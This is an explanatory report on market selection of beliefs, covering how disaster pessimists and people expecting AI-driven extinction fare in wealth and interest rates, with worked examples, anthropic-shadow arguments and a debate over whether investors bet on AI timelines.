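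The pessimists learn, but slowly. A typical century in this economy has about 14 recession years, of which one or two are deep, and after one the pessimists would still think that about a quarter of recessions are deep. Their fear also affects prices for longer in the bond economy, where there is no insurance to trade. Cogley and colleagues use the true probabilities to calculate the market price of risk, which is the extra return the market pays per unit of risk. It would be 0.044 if everyone were informed, but judging by historical returns it should be at least 0.25. With a full set of securities, it starts above 0.25 and drops below that within a few years. In the bond economy, it stays above 0.25 for almost a century when calculated from the pessimists' spending.

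All of this assumes that the pessimists expect to survive the catastrophe and be short of money afterward. People who expect extinction have less reason to save.

Whether pessimists keep their wealth also depends on how fear affects their saving. Li (2022), in *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*, a doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University, shows that selection still works against inaccurate beliefs in a model with disasters and incomplete markets if traders have logarithmic utility. These traders spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year whatever they expect, so pessimism changes which assets they buy but not the share of their wealth they save.

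In another chapter of the thesis, Li models pessimists who can hold shares and bonds but not disaster insurance. Their wealth relative to other traders' falls in normal times and rises sharply in disasters. Suppose pessimists keep half their money in shares and half in bonds, while optimists hold only shares. If shares usually return five percentage points more than bonds, the pessimists fall behind by about 2.5% a year. If shares then lose 40%, the pessimists lose 20%, and their wealth relative to the optimists' rises by a third, enough to make up for about twelve ordinary years. Li calibrated the model to the Great Depression, the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic, and warned against reading much into short-run changes in who holds the wealth.

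### Growth and caution

The survival theorem assumes that total output stays within fixed limits. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that the upper limit on output is unnecessary if relative risk aversion never rises above some fixed level. If relative risk aversion keeps rising as people get richer, traders with inaccurate beliefs can survive.

Cora knows that 60% of years are wet, while Dan thinks 50% are. After a typical century of trading, an extra dollar is worth 7.5 times as much to Dan as to Cora. With logarithmic utility, Cora is then spending 7.5 times as much as Dan. If instead each extra unit of spending divides the value of a further unit by about 2.7, no matter how rich the person already is, Cora spends only two units a year more than Dan.

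If Cora and Dan started with one unit each and output never grew, a gap of two units would take away most of Dan's spending. But if output grows 2% a year, they share about 14.5 units after a century. Cora spends 8.3 and Dan 6.2, or 43% of the total. After 500 years the gap is about 10 units out of 40,000, and each has practically half. Dan has lost his bets every century, but growth has made the losses trivial. He would do just as well if his mistake were about droughts or depressions, whether he was too gloomy or too cheerful.

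This rise in risk aversion is implausible. In the example, a person's relative risk aversion equals the number of units they spend, so it would be about 20,000 after 500 years. Kogan and colleagues show that much slower increases are enough when output grows steadily, and they call the usual assumption of constant relative risk aversion a "knife-edge case". But selection does work under that assumption.

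Kogan and colleagues also distinguish surviving from affecting prices. A trader's share of spending can shrink toward zero while still swinging up and down. If a tiny group's share moves between 0.1% and 0.3%, the rest of the economy's spending moves by 0.2%. If everyone else has a relative risk aversion of 100, that changes the value of an extra dollar to them by about 20%, enough to move prices a lot. They construct an economy where risk aversion rises just fast enough to sustain this effect forever, even as the responsible trader's share shrinks toward zero. A trader can also survive without affecting prices.

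If relative risk aversion has an upper limit and the traders' beliefs stay different, the inaccurate trader loses both their share of spending and their influence on the prices of claims on particular events. Kogan and colleagues note that this trader might still affect the prices of some long-lived assets.

### Saving more because prices look wrong

In the standard model, one number, the σ in the Ramsey rule, determines both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to shift spending over time. A person who is very averse to risk must therefore also want very steady spending. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) uses a separate number for each, as many models of asset prices now do. He finds that traders with inaccurate beliefs can survive, and sometimes take over the whole market, for a broad range of plausible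 values of the two numbers.

To see why, consider a trader who has lost nearly everything. Prices now reflect the beliefs of the other trader, who has nearly all the money. The poor trader disagrees with those beliefs, so many assets look mispriced to them, and they expect a high return from picking the right ones. Whether this makes them save more or less depends on σ. With no risk, a person's yearly spending as a fraction of wealth is

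σ × impatience + (1 − σ) × expected return

Suppose impatience is 4% a year. Someone with a σ of 1.5 spends 3.5% of their wealth each year if they expect a return of 5%, but only 2% if they expect 8%. With a σ of 0.5, they would spend more if they expected 8% than if they expected 5%.

Suppose the poor trader wrongly expects 8% and has a σ of 1.5, while the rich one correctly expects 5%. The poor trader saves more because they expect a higher return, so their wealth grows faster as long as their mistaken bets cost them less than 1.5 percentage points a year. If the rich trader became the poor one, they would see bargains and save more in turn, so neither trader's share of wealth shrinks to zero. Borovička finds that traders can survive this way even with beliefs arbitrarily far from the truth, because a bigger disagreement makes the apparent bargains bigger.

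Pessimists also benefit only if risk aversion is neither too low nor too high. If it is too low, a trader who has lost money makes very risky bets and tends to lose the rest, and this can happen to the accurate trader as easily as to the inaccurate one. If it is too high, shares pay a large premium, so the more optimistic trader, who holds more of them, eventually owns everything, even if the pessimist's beliefs are more accurate. Traders in this model disagree about the economy's growth rate, so the result doesn't carry over directly to beliefs about rare disasters. The result also requires a fairly high σ.

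### Crowds that defer to the price

Pessimists can also keep their wealth by moving their beliefs toward the market price. When traders do this in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, prices become more accurate than the most accurate trader's beliefs.

Ann and Ben, who put the chance of a flood at 10% and 60% when it is really 30%, show how this can happen. When both stuck to their beliefs, Ann slowly took all the money. But if each bets as if the chance were midway between their own belief and the price, the one with less money can win some back. When Ann has nearly all the money, the price is close to 10 cents, so Ben bets as if the chance were 35%. He wins money from her because 35% is much closer to the truth than her 10%. Ann also bets as if the chance were 35% when Ben has nearly all the money, since the price is then near 60 cents, and she wins money from him.

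Ann and Ben's shares of the wealth balance when the price is about 27 cents, with Ann holding about two thirds. Luck moves the price, but it tends to return to that level. The price is more accurate than either of their opinions. Ben thinks floods are twice as likely as they are, but he keeps about a third of the wealth indefinitely because he doesn't fully trust his own opinion.

Deferring to the price helps these traders because some of them overestimate the chance of a flood and others underestimate it. If every trader in the market underestimated it, deferring to the price wouldn't help anyone, and the most accurate trader would still gain wealth at the others' expense.

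### How long selection takes

Markets may remove inaccurate beliefs too slowly to matter in practice. Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models investors who misjudge the economy's average growth rate. If everyone has the same preferences, the mistaken investors' share of wealth shrinks toward zero, but when Yan calibrated the model, this process was "excessively slow". Slight differences in preferences, such as a little more patience, can also let an investor with persistently inaccurate beliefs dominate the market.

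A short calculation shows where the slowness comes from. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of s, and a trader's estimate of average growth is off by e, their spending relative to an accurate trader's typically shrinks at a yearly rate of

(e/s)² / (2 × relative risk aversion)

Suppose two traders start out spending the same, with a relative risk aversion of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A trader whose estimate is off by a quarter of a point still accounts for about 45% of spending after a century. The share is 31% for an error of half a point and about 4% for a full point. The loss depends on the square of the error, so small errors reduce a trader's share very little. A century of data would make an estimate that is off by half a point look very unlikely, so people could discover the mistake from statistics long before the market removed it.

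Large mistakes about growth are expensive. Chen and colleagues work out a case with the same volatility and risk aversion where growth averages 2.5% a year but pessimists expect none. Even if the pessimists start with 99% of the wealth, there is a 92% chance that they have less than 1% after 50 years. The disaster pessimists in the earlier table lose far less, going from 50% to 44% over 50 years without a disaster. Beliefs about average growth are tested every year, while beliefs about rare disasters are tested mainly when one happens, and until then the pessimists pay only a small premium.

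The comparison so far has been with someone who knows how often disasters happen, but in real markets nobody knows. Kogan and colleagues show that if two traders with logarithmic utility are both unsure of the growth rate and both learn by Bayes' rule, both survive, however biased their starting guesses. The same reasoning applies to disasters, though a pessimist may survive with only a small share of the wealth. Suppose two such traders can bet on whether each recession will be deep. One starts with the beliefs of Cogley and colleagues' pessimists, and the other with no opinion about what proportion of recessions are deep. If the true proportion is one in ten and the traders begin with equal wealth, the pessimist's share settles at about 4%. Both eventually learn the truth, and after that neither can win money from the other, so the pessimist never makes up the early losses.

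### Wages, heirs and new believers

Most models of market selection have a fixed set of traders who live forever. Real people earn wages, die and leave money to others, and new investors arrive every year with their own beliefs. A belief can therefore persist in the market even if its holders steadily lose money.

Brown and Rogers (2009), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs with Finite-Lived Agents*, model families in which each parent spends a lifetime learning about an asset, and the child inherits the money but starts again from the family's original opinion. Nobody lives long enough to be sure of the truth, so disagreement never disappears and keeps affecting prices.

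Experience can also give whole generations different beliefs. In a thesis chapter written with Xiaowen Lei, Li uses household data from China to show that generations who lived through economic disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that ended in famine around 1960, put less of their wealth into risky assets, even when a similar disaster is unlikely in their lifetimes. As a result, they accumulate less wealth than other generations. Their pessimism came from living through the disaster, so it didn't depend on the market keeping them rich.

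Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang (2023) treat investment styles as ideas that spread between investors, so how long a style lasts can depend on how well it spreads as well as on its returns.

How much wealth people with a losing belief keep depends on how fast they lose money and how much new money goes to people who agree with them. Suppose that people who share Dan's belief lose 2% a year relative to people who share Cora's, as in the original example, and that 3% of all wealth passes to new savers each year through wages or inheritance. If half of the new savers agree with Dan, his side's share of wealth settles at about 35%. If only a tenth do, it settles at about 6%. Without the new money, it would go to zero.

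The same arithmetic applies to a group that loses wealth by spending it, because wages replenish savings no matter how they were lost. If the group gains members who already have savings or high salaries, its share of wealth can rise even while each member's own wealth falls.

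## What happens to the wealth of someone who expects extinction?

The pessimists in the last section saved or bought insurance because they expected to live through the disaster. Someone who expects extinction can lose most of their wealth relative to other people by spending a larger fraction of it every year, even if they never make a losing bet. The numbers in this section are this report's own worked example, using the model with logarithmic utility that Blume and Easley used to show how markets select beliefs.

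### From a hazard to a spending rate

Suppose Fay thinks there is a 10% chance each year that humanity will go extinct, if it hasn't already. This probability is her extinction hazard. Gus thinks the chance is zero. Both have a discount factor of 0.96.

A dollar that Fay saves for next year helps her only if she is alive to spend it, which she thinks is 90% likely. She therefore multiplies her discount factor of 0.96 by 0.9, which gives next year a weight of 0.864, the year after 0.864² = 0.746, and so on. In general, a yearly extinction risk of d turns a discount factor of b into b(1 − d). *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) derives the same rule from a model in which people risk both their own death and human extinction.

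Fay's saving doesn't depend on how bad she thinks extinction would be, because nothing she saves can change what happens afterward. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) rely on this in *Pricing Transformative AI* when they set wellbeing after extinction to zero, since people in their model would make the same choices with any other fixed number. Dread might lead Fay to donate money to prevent extinction, but the donations would also come out of her savings. Growiec and Prettner argue that fear even weakens the case for paying for prevention, because the benefits come in future years, which a frightened person already gives less weight.

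Fay's effective discount factor is 0.864, so each year she spends 13.6% of her wealth and invests the other 86.4%. Gus spends 4%, as Dan did, and invests 96%. Both earn the same interest rate, so it doesn't affect their relative wealth. Each year, the ratio of Fay's wealth to Gus's is multiplied by 0.864/0.96 = 0.9, which is 1 − d.

The true chance of extinction doesn't appear in this calculation. Dan, who misjudged the chance of a wet year, lost money to Cora in wet years but won some back in dry ones. Fay has no winning years, because nobody would be alive to be richer after an extinction. If humanity lasts 30 years, Fay will be much poorer than Gus, and just as poor if she was right about the 10% hazard as if the hazard was zero. At a hazard of 10% a year, humanity has only a 4% chance of lasting that long.

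Fay's survival index is the same whether we count her fear as impatience or as a mistake. If there is no real danger, the relative entropy of the truth with respect to her belief is −log(0.9), or 0.105 a year. Subtracting this from the log of her ordinary discount factor gives log(0.864), the same as if she were merely impatient. Dan's mistake lowered his index by 0.020, about as much as a 2% annual extinction hazard would.

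Ordinary differences in patience may be larger than this. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis in which the average discount rate measured in experiments is about 33% a year, while economic models of whole countries use about 5%. Fay's rate is about 16%. If the experiments are a good guide to how people save, many people who have never thought about extinction save less than Fay does.

### Thirty years of spending down

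Suppose Fay and Gus start with $100 each and are the only people in an economy whose output never grows. Fay spends $13.60 in the first year and Gus spends $4, so Fay accounts for 77% of spending although she owns half the wealth.

People with logarithmic utility adjust their saving until their spending next year equals their spending this year × (1 + r) × b(1 − d), where r is the interest rate. Total spending can't change, because output doesn't. Adding up both people's spending therefore gives

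1 + r = 1 / (b × (1 − D))

where D is the average hazard, weighted by each person's share of current spending. At the start D is 7.7%, and the interest rate is 12.9%. It would be 4.2% if everyone were like Gus and 15.7% if everyone were like Fay.

| Years from now | Fay's share of wealth | Fay's share of spending | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 77% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 54% | 10.1% |
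| 20 | 11% | 29% | 7.3% |
| 30 | 4% | 13% | 5.5% |
| Gus alone | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

Fay therefore raises the interest rate by spending down her wealth, before her belief's effect on the rate fades. If the rate depended on wealth shares instead, it would start at 9.6%.

The high interest rate also slows Fay's losses in dollars. She has $98 after one year, $70 after ten and $16 after thirty, while Gus's $100 grows to $201 after ten years and $385 after thirty. Their combined wealth doubles over the 30 years, even though the economy produces no more, because claims on future output become more valuable as the interest rate falls. Gus has bought most of those claims from Fay, many while they were cheap.

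People with Fay's beliefs probably own a very small share of wealth. If they start with 1% of it, they raise the interest rate by about 0.35 percentage points. The effect falls to 0.12 points after ten years and to less than 0.02 after thirty. A group that owns 2% of wealth and believes the hazard is 5% would raise the rate by about 0.2 points, twice the 0.1 points we get by multiplying that hazard by their share of wealth.

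Milder fears of extinction reduce a person's share of wealth much more slowly. Someone who starts with the same wealth as Gus and believes there is a 1% chance of extinction each year spends 5% of their wealth a year and still has 43% of their combined wealth after 30 years. If they believe the annual chance is 2%, their share is 35%, and at 5% it is 18%.

### A fear with a date

People who worry about AI often expect the danger to come at a particular time. Suppose Hal thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction in year 5 and no danger before or after. He gives the first five years the same weights as Gus does and every later year half as much. With logarithmic utility, people divide their wealth among years in proportion to these weights. If this year has a weight of 1, Hal's weights add up to 14.8 and Gus's to 25, so Hal spends 1.69 times as much as Gus this year out of the same wealth.

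After five years of spending, Hal's wealth has fallen by about 16% relative to Gus's. If humanity survives and Hal decides that the danger is over, he goes back to spending 4% of his wealth a year. His spending then drops from 1.69 times Gus's to 0.84 times Gus's, and the ratio stays there.

| Chance of extinction in year 5 | First year's spending relative to Gus's | Relative wealth lost before year 5 |
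|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 | 2% |
| 25% | 1.26 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.69 | 16% |
| 80% | 2.88 | 42% |
| 90% | 3.76 | 62% |
| 99% | 5.19 | 95% |
| 100% | 5.42 | 100% |

Only people who are nearly certain of extinction spend almost everything. In the table, a person who is 80% sure keeps more than half as much wealth as Gus, and a person who thinks the chance is 25% keeps nearly as much as Gus. This fits the LessWrong commenter's argument that someone 80% sure of dying soon still needs a plan for the other 20%.

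The later the expected date, the more wealth Hal has lost by the time it arrives, because he spends extra for longer. If the 50% chance is in year 15, he spends only 1.37 times as much as Gus at first, but by year 15 he has lost 31% relative to Gus. Postponing the date adds to the loss. If Hal survives year 5, decides that the danger is in year 10, and keeps postponing it this way, he loses another 16% each time and has 36% as much wealth as Gus after 30 years.

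Fear of a catastrophe at a particular date affects only the interest rates on loans that run past that date. If Hal and Gus start with equal wealth, one-year loans before the dangerous year still carry 4.2% interest, but a loan agreed now for the dangerous year itself, from year 4 to year 5, carries 52%. A ten-year bond that pays everything at the end yields 8.2% a year. If people like Hal own 1% of the wealth, the loan for the dangerous year carries 5.0%, and the ten-year bond yields less than a tenth of a percentage point above 4.2%.

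### Wages, children and factories

The example assumes that Fay can spend her future wages today, though no bank would lend her money on those terms. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year and has $250,000 in savings. At an interest rate of 4.2%, her wages from now on are worth $1.5 million, so in the model she has $1.75 million and spends $238,000 of it this year.

If Fay can't borrow at all, she spends about $132,000 in the first year, cuts her spending by a tenth each year, and runs out of savings after eight years. From then on she lives on her wages. Gus, with the same wage and starting savings, spends $70,000 every year and keeps his $250,000. The limit on borrowing keeps Fay out of debt and slows her spending, but it also makes her savings reach zero rather than only approach it.

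In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that if households differ in patience, the patient ones will eventually own all the capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for an economy where nobody can borrow, showing that the most patient household owns everything after a finite time. Hayashi (2020) notes that this happens regardless of what people earn or how much they start with. But Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, show that when new people keep arriving with no wealth, less patient households can in some cases continue to hold capital.

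Borrowing limits also change whose beliefs affect the interest rate. In the simplest model with borrowing limits that Chow and colleagues discuss, the rate depends on the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. Once Fay has spent her savings and can't borrow, she can't spend more than she earns, so her fear can't raise the rate any further. The remaining savers are people like Gus, who will lend at about 4.2%. If everyone feared extinction, the rate would still rise, because the marginal saver would be afraid too.

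People can leave money to their children when they die, but not if humanity goes extinct. Growiec and Prettner compare selfish people with members of a dynasty, who care about their descendants. If a person has a 1% chance of dying each year and humanity has a 1% chance of going extinct, a selfish person discounts the future by about 2% a year. A dynasty of constant size discounts it by about 1%, because births make up for deaths. Wellbeing 50 years from now then has 37% of the weight of wellbeing today for the selfish person and 61% for the dynasty. Both count the full risk of extinction, so a parent with a dangerous illness may keep saving for their children while a parent who expects extinction stops.

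Bequests can still slow the loss of wealth. If Fay's parents save as Gus does and leave her their money, her wealth recovers each time she inherits. Her own children may not share her fear, in which case they would save whatever she leaves them at the ordinary rate.

The example also assumes that the economy can't produce more consumer goods by building fewer machines. If it can, companies facing a 12.9% interest rate cut investment, and the workers and materials this frees produce goods for Fay to buy instead. The extra supply keeps the rate from rising as far.

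If investment adjusts so easily that the interest rate stays at 4.2%, Fay's wealth still shrinks by a tenth each year relative to Gus's, because the interest rate cancels out of the comparison. But she no longer earns a high return on what she has left, so her $100 falls to $35 after ten years instead of $70. Her fear then affects how much the country invests but not bond prices. Real economies are somewhere between these two cases, so a given amount of fear would probably raise rates by less than the table shows.

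### Is the loss a bias?

Fay's share of wealth shrinks at the same rate as a Bayesian observer's confidence in her view, though it can look as if the market is ignoring someone who may be right. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that Fay's 10% annual risk of extinction and Gus's zero are equally likely. Each year without extinction is slight evidence against Fay's estimate. After ten such years, the observer gives it a probability of 0.9¹⁰/(1 + 0.9¹⁰), or 26%, which is also her share of the wealth.

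Fay's view affects the interest rate for longer, because the rate depends on spending. Her share of spending also follows Bayes' rule, but it starts at 77%. After ten years, the interest rate in the example is 10.1%, whereas an observer who began at 50% would expect 6.9%. Spending down therefore gives Fay more influence on the bond market at first than her wealth would.

This defence of the market works if the danger is the same every year, but not if the danger is still to come. Hal and Gus both expected to survive the first five years, so surviving them is no evidence for either view. A Bayesian observer who started out undecided would still be undecided just before year 5, but Hal's share of the wealth would already have fallen from 50% to 46%. If humanity then survived year 5, the observer would lower the probability of Hal's view to 33%, while his share of the wealth would stay at 46%.

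The loss is small for Hal but large for people who are more certain. Someone who puts the chance of extinction in year 5 at 90% loses 62% of their relative wealth before anything has happened to test their belief. They then have less money to bet on their other beliefs, such as which AI companies will succeed.

The bond market doesn't have this problem in the example. Hal spends 1.69 times as much as Gus every year until the danger arrives, so his view keeps the same weight in the rate on loans that run past year 5. This holds only while he can keep spending. Fay couldn't borrow, and her savings ran out after eight years. People who expect extinction in 15 or 20 years could also run out of money well before the date.

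### Does survival count as evidence?

The comparison with a Bayesian observer assumes that surviving is evidence against the danger. Some people doubt this, because nobody could have observed the alternative. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, responds to the argument that predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong by pointing out that people are only around to notice the wrong ones, so "doomsday preachers may be great at their job". If this is right, Fay can say that her losses are not evidence against her belief.

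The post relies on an idea from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), who argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that observers systematically underestimate how often catastrophes happen if those catastrophes tend to kill all observers. In their example, there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Each period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption with survivors, and a 45% chance of extinction. Among periods that leave survivors, only 5 in 55 have an eruption, so survivors typically find one eruption in every 11 periods and underestimate the rate by a factor of 5.5.

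Toby Crisford, who disputed the idea in the comments on that post and in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), compares it to an experiment with a biased coin. Someone with a blue tile flips the coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, there is some chance that they paint the tile red. People whose tile stays blue will on average have seen fewer heads than expected from the coin's bias. But anyone who has counted the heads can estimate the bias from the count, and they learn nothing more from the tile's color. Crisford couldn't see why being alive should be different from having a blue tile.

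Thomas (2024) reaches the same conclusion in more detail in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He agrees that survivors of frequent eruptions would tend to find few of them in the record. But long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and in his analysis the two effects cancel out. Suppose the record covers 22 periods with two eruptions. That record is about 5,000 times more likely if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2. The chance that both eruptions left survivors is 1% in either case, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

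He also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies Earth from a safe planet. Because she could have found that humanity had died out, nobody would say her evidence is biased. She should conclude from Earth's quiet history that eruptions are rare. Jack, a human, has the same geological record as Jill and knows nearly all the same facts. Thomas sees no reason for Jack to change his estimate when he learns that he is Jack and not Jill.

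The dispute then depends on the more basic question of what people should conclude from their own existence. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe two rival principles. The Self-Indication Assumption treats a person's existence as evidence for theories that make that existence more likely, which tend to be theories on which more people exist. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers, and the conclusions depend on who counts as an observer. Thomas does not choose between them. He holds that people should match their beliefs to the known chances in normal situations, even if the outcome affects how many people there are, and he expects this to be controversial.

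Rose (2024) called the argument a significant update in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that links to Thomas's paper, and commenters tested the argument on both principles. One of them, Trammell, supposed that the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10 and that the world lasts at most two years. On either principle, someone alive in the second year should lower their probability for the higher risk from 1/2 to 5/14, or about 36%, which is also the result of ordinary updating. The method that Brewer and colleagues favor, which multiplies the chance that a person with your memories exists by the chance of being that person, gives the same answer.

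Trammell said a person would get no update at all only if they reasoned as if someone had first picked a year at random and then picked a world with people alive in it. Trammell didn't think anyone held that view.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, objected that the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption disagree if there are other planets. With two planets in Trammell's example, the first gives 38.5% and the second gives 35.7%. Trammell replied that this gap exists before anyone has survived anything, because a person who reasons as if picked at random already leans toward worlds with fewer people, where extinction comes early. Finnveden found this convincing, though he thought a narrower definition of an observer could still produce an anthropic shadow. Even on Finnveden's figures, survival is strong evidence against the higher risk.

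Fay therefore can't easily dismiss the years she has survived if she thinks the hazard was the same in all of them. But which years count depends on the hazard. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to estimate the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If the risk per year is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt), so lasting 200,000 years would be extremely unlikely unless μ were low. The paper concludes that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

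They also checked for an anthropic shadow by supposing that humans needed time to develop the ability to study their own past. In their simplest model, even an extremely slow process raised the upper bounds by less than a factor of two. If the true risk were high, the few species that lasted long enough to do science would typically have developed it quickly, so they would have a short history. The correction becomes large only if developing science takes a nearly fixed amount of time, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks no correction is needed even then.

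These estimates don't apply to AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say no similar guarantee exists for risks our ancestors didn't face. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction each year must have a new danger in mind, because at that rate humanity would have had about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving the last hundred years. Only survival since the danger began can count as evidence against their view. If Fay thinks it began three years ago, a Bayesian observer who gave her view a 50% chance then would still give it 42% now.

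### Expecting to be too rich to care

Fay would behave the same way if she expected AI to make everyone so rich that money no longer mattered. Andrews and Farboodi call extinction "doom" and this outcome "bliss". Someone who sees a 4% annual chance of doom and a 6% annual chance of bliss therefore spends 13.6% of their wealth a year, as Fay does, and their wealth falls behind Gus's as quickly as hers does.

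Expecting to become richer doesn't have this effect. With logarithmic utility, someone who expects the economy to grow by 30% a year still spends 4% of their wealth, although they may want to borrow against the higher wages they expect. They lose wealth relative to Gus only if they make bad investments.

Chow and colleagues cite work by Trammell showing that if AI keeps producing new goods, people can value an extra dollar as much as ever, however much they consume. The same could happen if people care mostly about having more than their neighbors. In either case, people who expect extinction still have a reason to spend early, but people who expect an economic boom do not.

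People may also expect the riches to go to others. That was the reason to save in Maresca's model, where a household with twice the wealth gets twice as much AI labor in the baseline version. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) uses a similar model, in which each year brings some chance of an AI singularity that either causes extinction or leaves ordinary households with a smaller share of the economy. AI companies' dividends rise in the second case, but households can't buy the founders' shares or other private stakes.

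A worker who expects a singularity to bring either extinction or poverty has reasons both to spend and to save. Suppose the worker sees a 5% chance that a singularity next year causes extinction and a 5% chance that it halves the worker's spending. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much if the worker's spending has halved, and nothing after extinction. The worker therefore values a safe dollar next year at 0.96 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 0) = 0.96, the same as Gus does, and would lend at 4.2% despite the 5% chance of extinction. The worker would also pay extra for shares in AI companies, because they pay the most if the worker becomes poor.

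## Why do people who expect catastrophe not bet on it?

Fay spends down her wealth, but for years she still has some that she could bet on her view. Informed traders who do this in an ordinary market get richer and push the price toward their view. Some economists take the shortage of such bets as a sign that people who say they expect extinction don't really believe it.

### A machine that pays a day late

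The argument that Chow and colleagues drew from low interest rates assumes that informed investors would trade on what they expect. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, replied that investors who expect transformative AI soon have no reason to. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

Jakob imagines a machine that takes a dollar and pays out $100 at some unknown later date, plus interest for the wait. Patient investors would pay about $99 for the chance to use it today. Suppose instead that the machine pays one day after transformative AI arrives, when everyone is either dead or so rich that money hardly matters. Whoever owns it on the last day gets nothing of value, so nobody will buy it then. A buyer one day earlier couldn't resell it, so they won't pay for it either, and the same reasoning applies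 to every earlier day. The machine is therefore worth nothing today, even if everyone knows the payment is coming.

Jakob concludes that investors who expect transformative AI soon will spend a bit more or take longer vacations, but they won't bet on it.

The argument about the machine is valid, but a bet on interest rates can pay while people are still alive to collect. When rates rise, the prices of existing bonds fall, so an investor can profit by shorting them, which means selling borrowed bonds now and buying them back later for less. Chow and colleagues estimate that a fund of long-term inflation-linked US government bonds would lose about 60% if real rates rose by three percentage points. Their rule of thumb overstates the loss when rates rise a lot. For example, a single payment due in 20 years loses about 44% of its value if its yield goes from 2% to 5%. But they are right that investors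 could make a lot of money. They put the loss on US government bonds with more than ten years to run at about $1 trillion.

Jakob accepts that interest rates could rise before the catastrophe, but he sees no reason to expect this unless a great many people start saving less. On this view, a bet on rising rates is a bet that ordinary savers will notice the danger early enough for the winner to enjoy the money.

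Winnings are worth less to someone who has less time to spend them. Suppose Fay spends $50,000 a year and wins $100,000. If she has five years to live, she can spend 40% more each year. If she has a week, she has to spend all the money by then, and with logarithmic utility it is worth only about a nineteenth as much to her.

Several people who commented on Jakob's post thought a bet would pay out before the transformation. Joel Becker wrote that anyone who believes transformative AI is coming should expect others to realize it too, and could place the bet and then try to persuade them. Maresca ran Jakob's induction in the opposite direction. If savers will cut back one day before the transformation, investors should short bonds two days before, and others three days before, so rates rise long in advance.

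Maresca's chain starts only if somebody wants the profit from the last trade. He assumed people would, because being richer than others could still bring prestige or political power after the transformation. Jakob found this implausible. He added that if extra money still mattered that much, people would have less reason to stop saving, and interest rates wouldn't rise as Chow and colleagues predict. If the transformation is extinction, the chain can start only if savers become frightened months or years ahead.

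Stories about AI sometimes frighten investors. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a blog post imagining that by 2028 AI had raised unemployment above 10% and set off a financial crisis. The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) reports that the post briefly shook Wall Street and sent software shares down again after earlier losses. Anyone already betting against those shares could have made money. But the post described a crisis that people would survive, so we can't infer from this episode how investors would react to a growing fear of extinction.

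### How many savers would it take?

Jakob says interest rates would move only if something like tens of millions of people changed how much they save. He puts the world's balance sheets at $500 trillion or more and yearly saving at between a quarter and a third of world output, so even the richest people couldn't consume enough to move rates.

The model with Fay and Gus gives a similar answer. If people with Fay's beliefs own 1% of all wealth, they raise the interest rate by about a third of a percentage point. Total wealth is $500 trillion, so 1% is $5 trillion, or the wealth of 20 million people with $250,000 each. To raise the rate by three percentage points, they would need about 10% of all wealth, or 200 million such people.

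The number of people matters less than how much money they have. Five thousand people with a billion dollars each would also own $5 trillion. They would have trouble spending 13.6% of it a year on themselves, but they could give it away, and if the recipients spent it, the supply of savings would fall just as much. Chow and colleagues recommend something similar for donors who expect transformative AI soon, which is to borrow at low rates and spend the money on AI safety now. If enough wealthy people did this, rates could rise with far fewer than tens of millions of people taking part.

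Jakob compares interest rates to "a poll of upper middle class consumers" in the United States and Europe. The comparison holds as long as very few billionaires expect catastrophe and spend accordingly.

### Betting on the boom

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the economics of advanced AI, objected in the comments that people who expected transformative AI had already made a lot of money by investing in the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies can gain value even if AI eventually kills or dispossesses every investor, as long as enough investors expect ownership to keep its value. Shulman said he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on AI shares because the returns were better than from betting on interest rates.

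He also argued that property could survive the transformation. Governments that want to build powerful AI will need chips and talent, so they have a reason to promise to pay the people who supply them and to keep that promise.

Jakob answered that he agreed with all of this. He had used the narrow definition from the post he was criticizing, in which transformative AI brings either extinction or wealth for everyone, to show that the post's conclusion didn't follow even then. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, pointed out that Jakob's post said investors couldn't win by betting on near-term AI, while Shulman said they could. Jakob then edited his post to say that he thought the definition was unrealistic.

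Shulman and Jakob therefore agree that interest rates are a poor guide to what informed investors believe about AI. In April 2023, Shulman thought rates were low mainly because investors who controlled most of the money didn't expect transformative AI soon. He based this on their public statements and conversations with them.

Shares in AI companies have earned high returns since then, though with large swings. Cowen mentions that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026.

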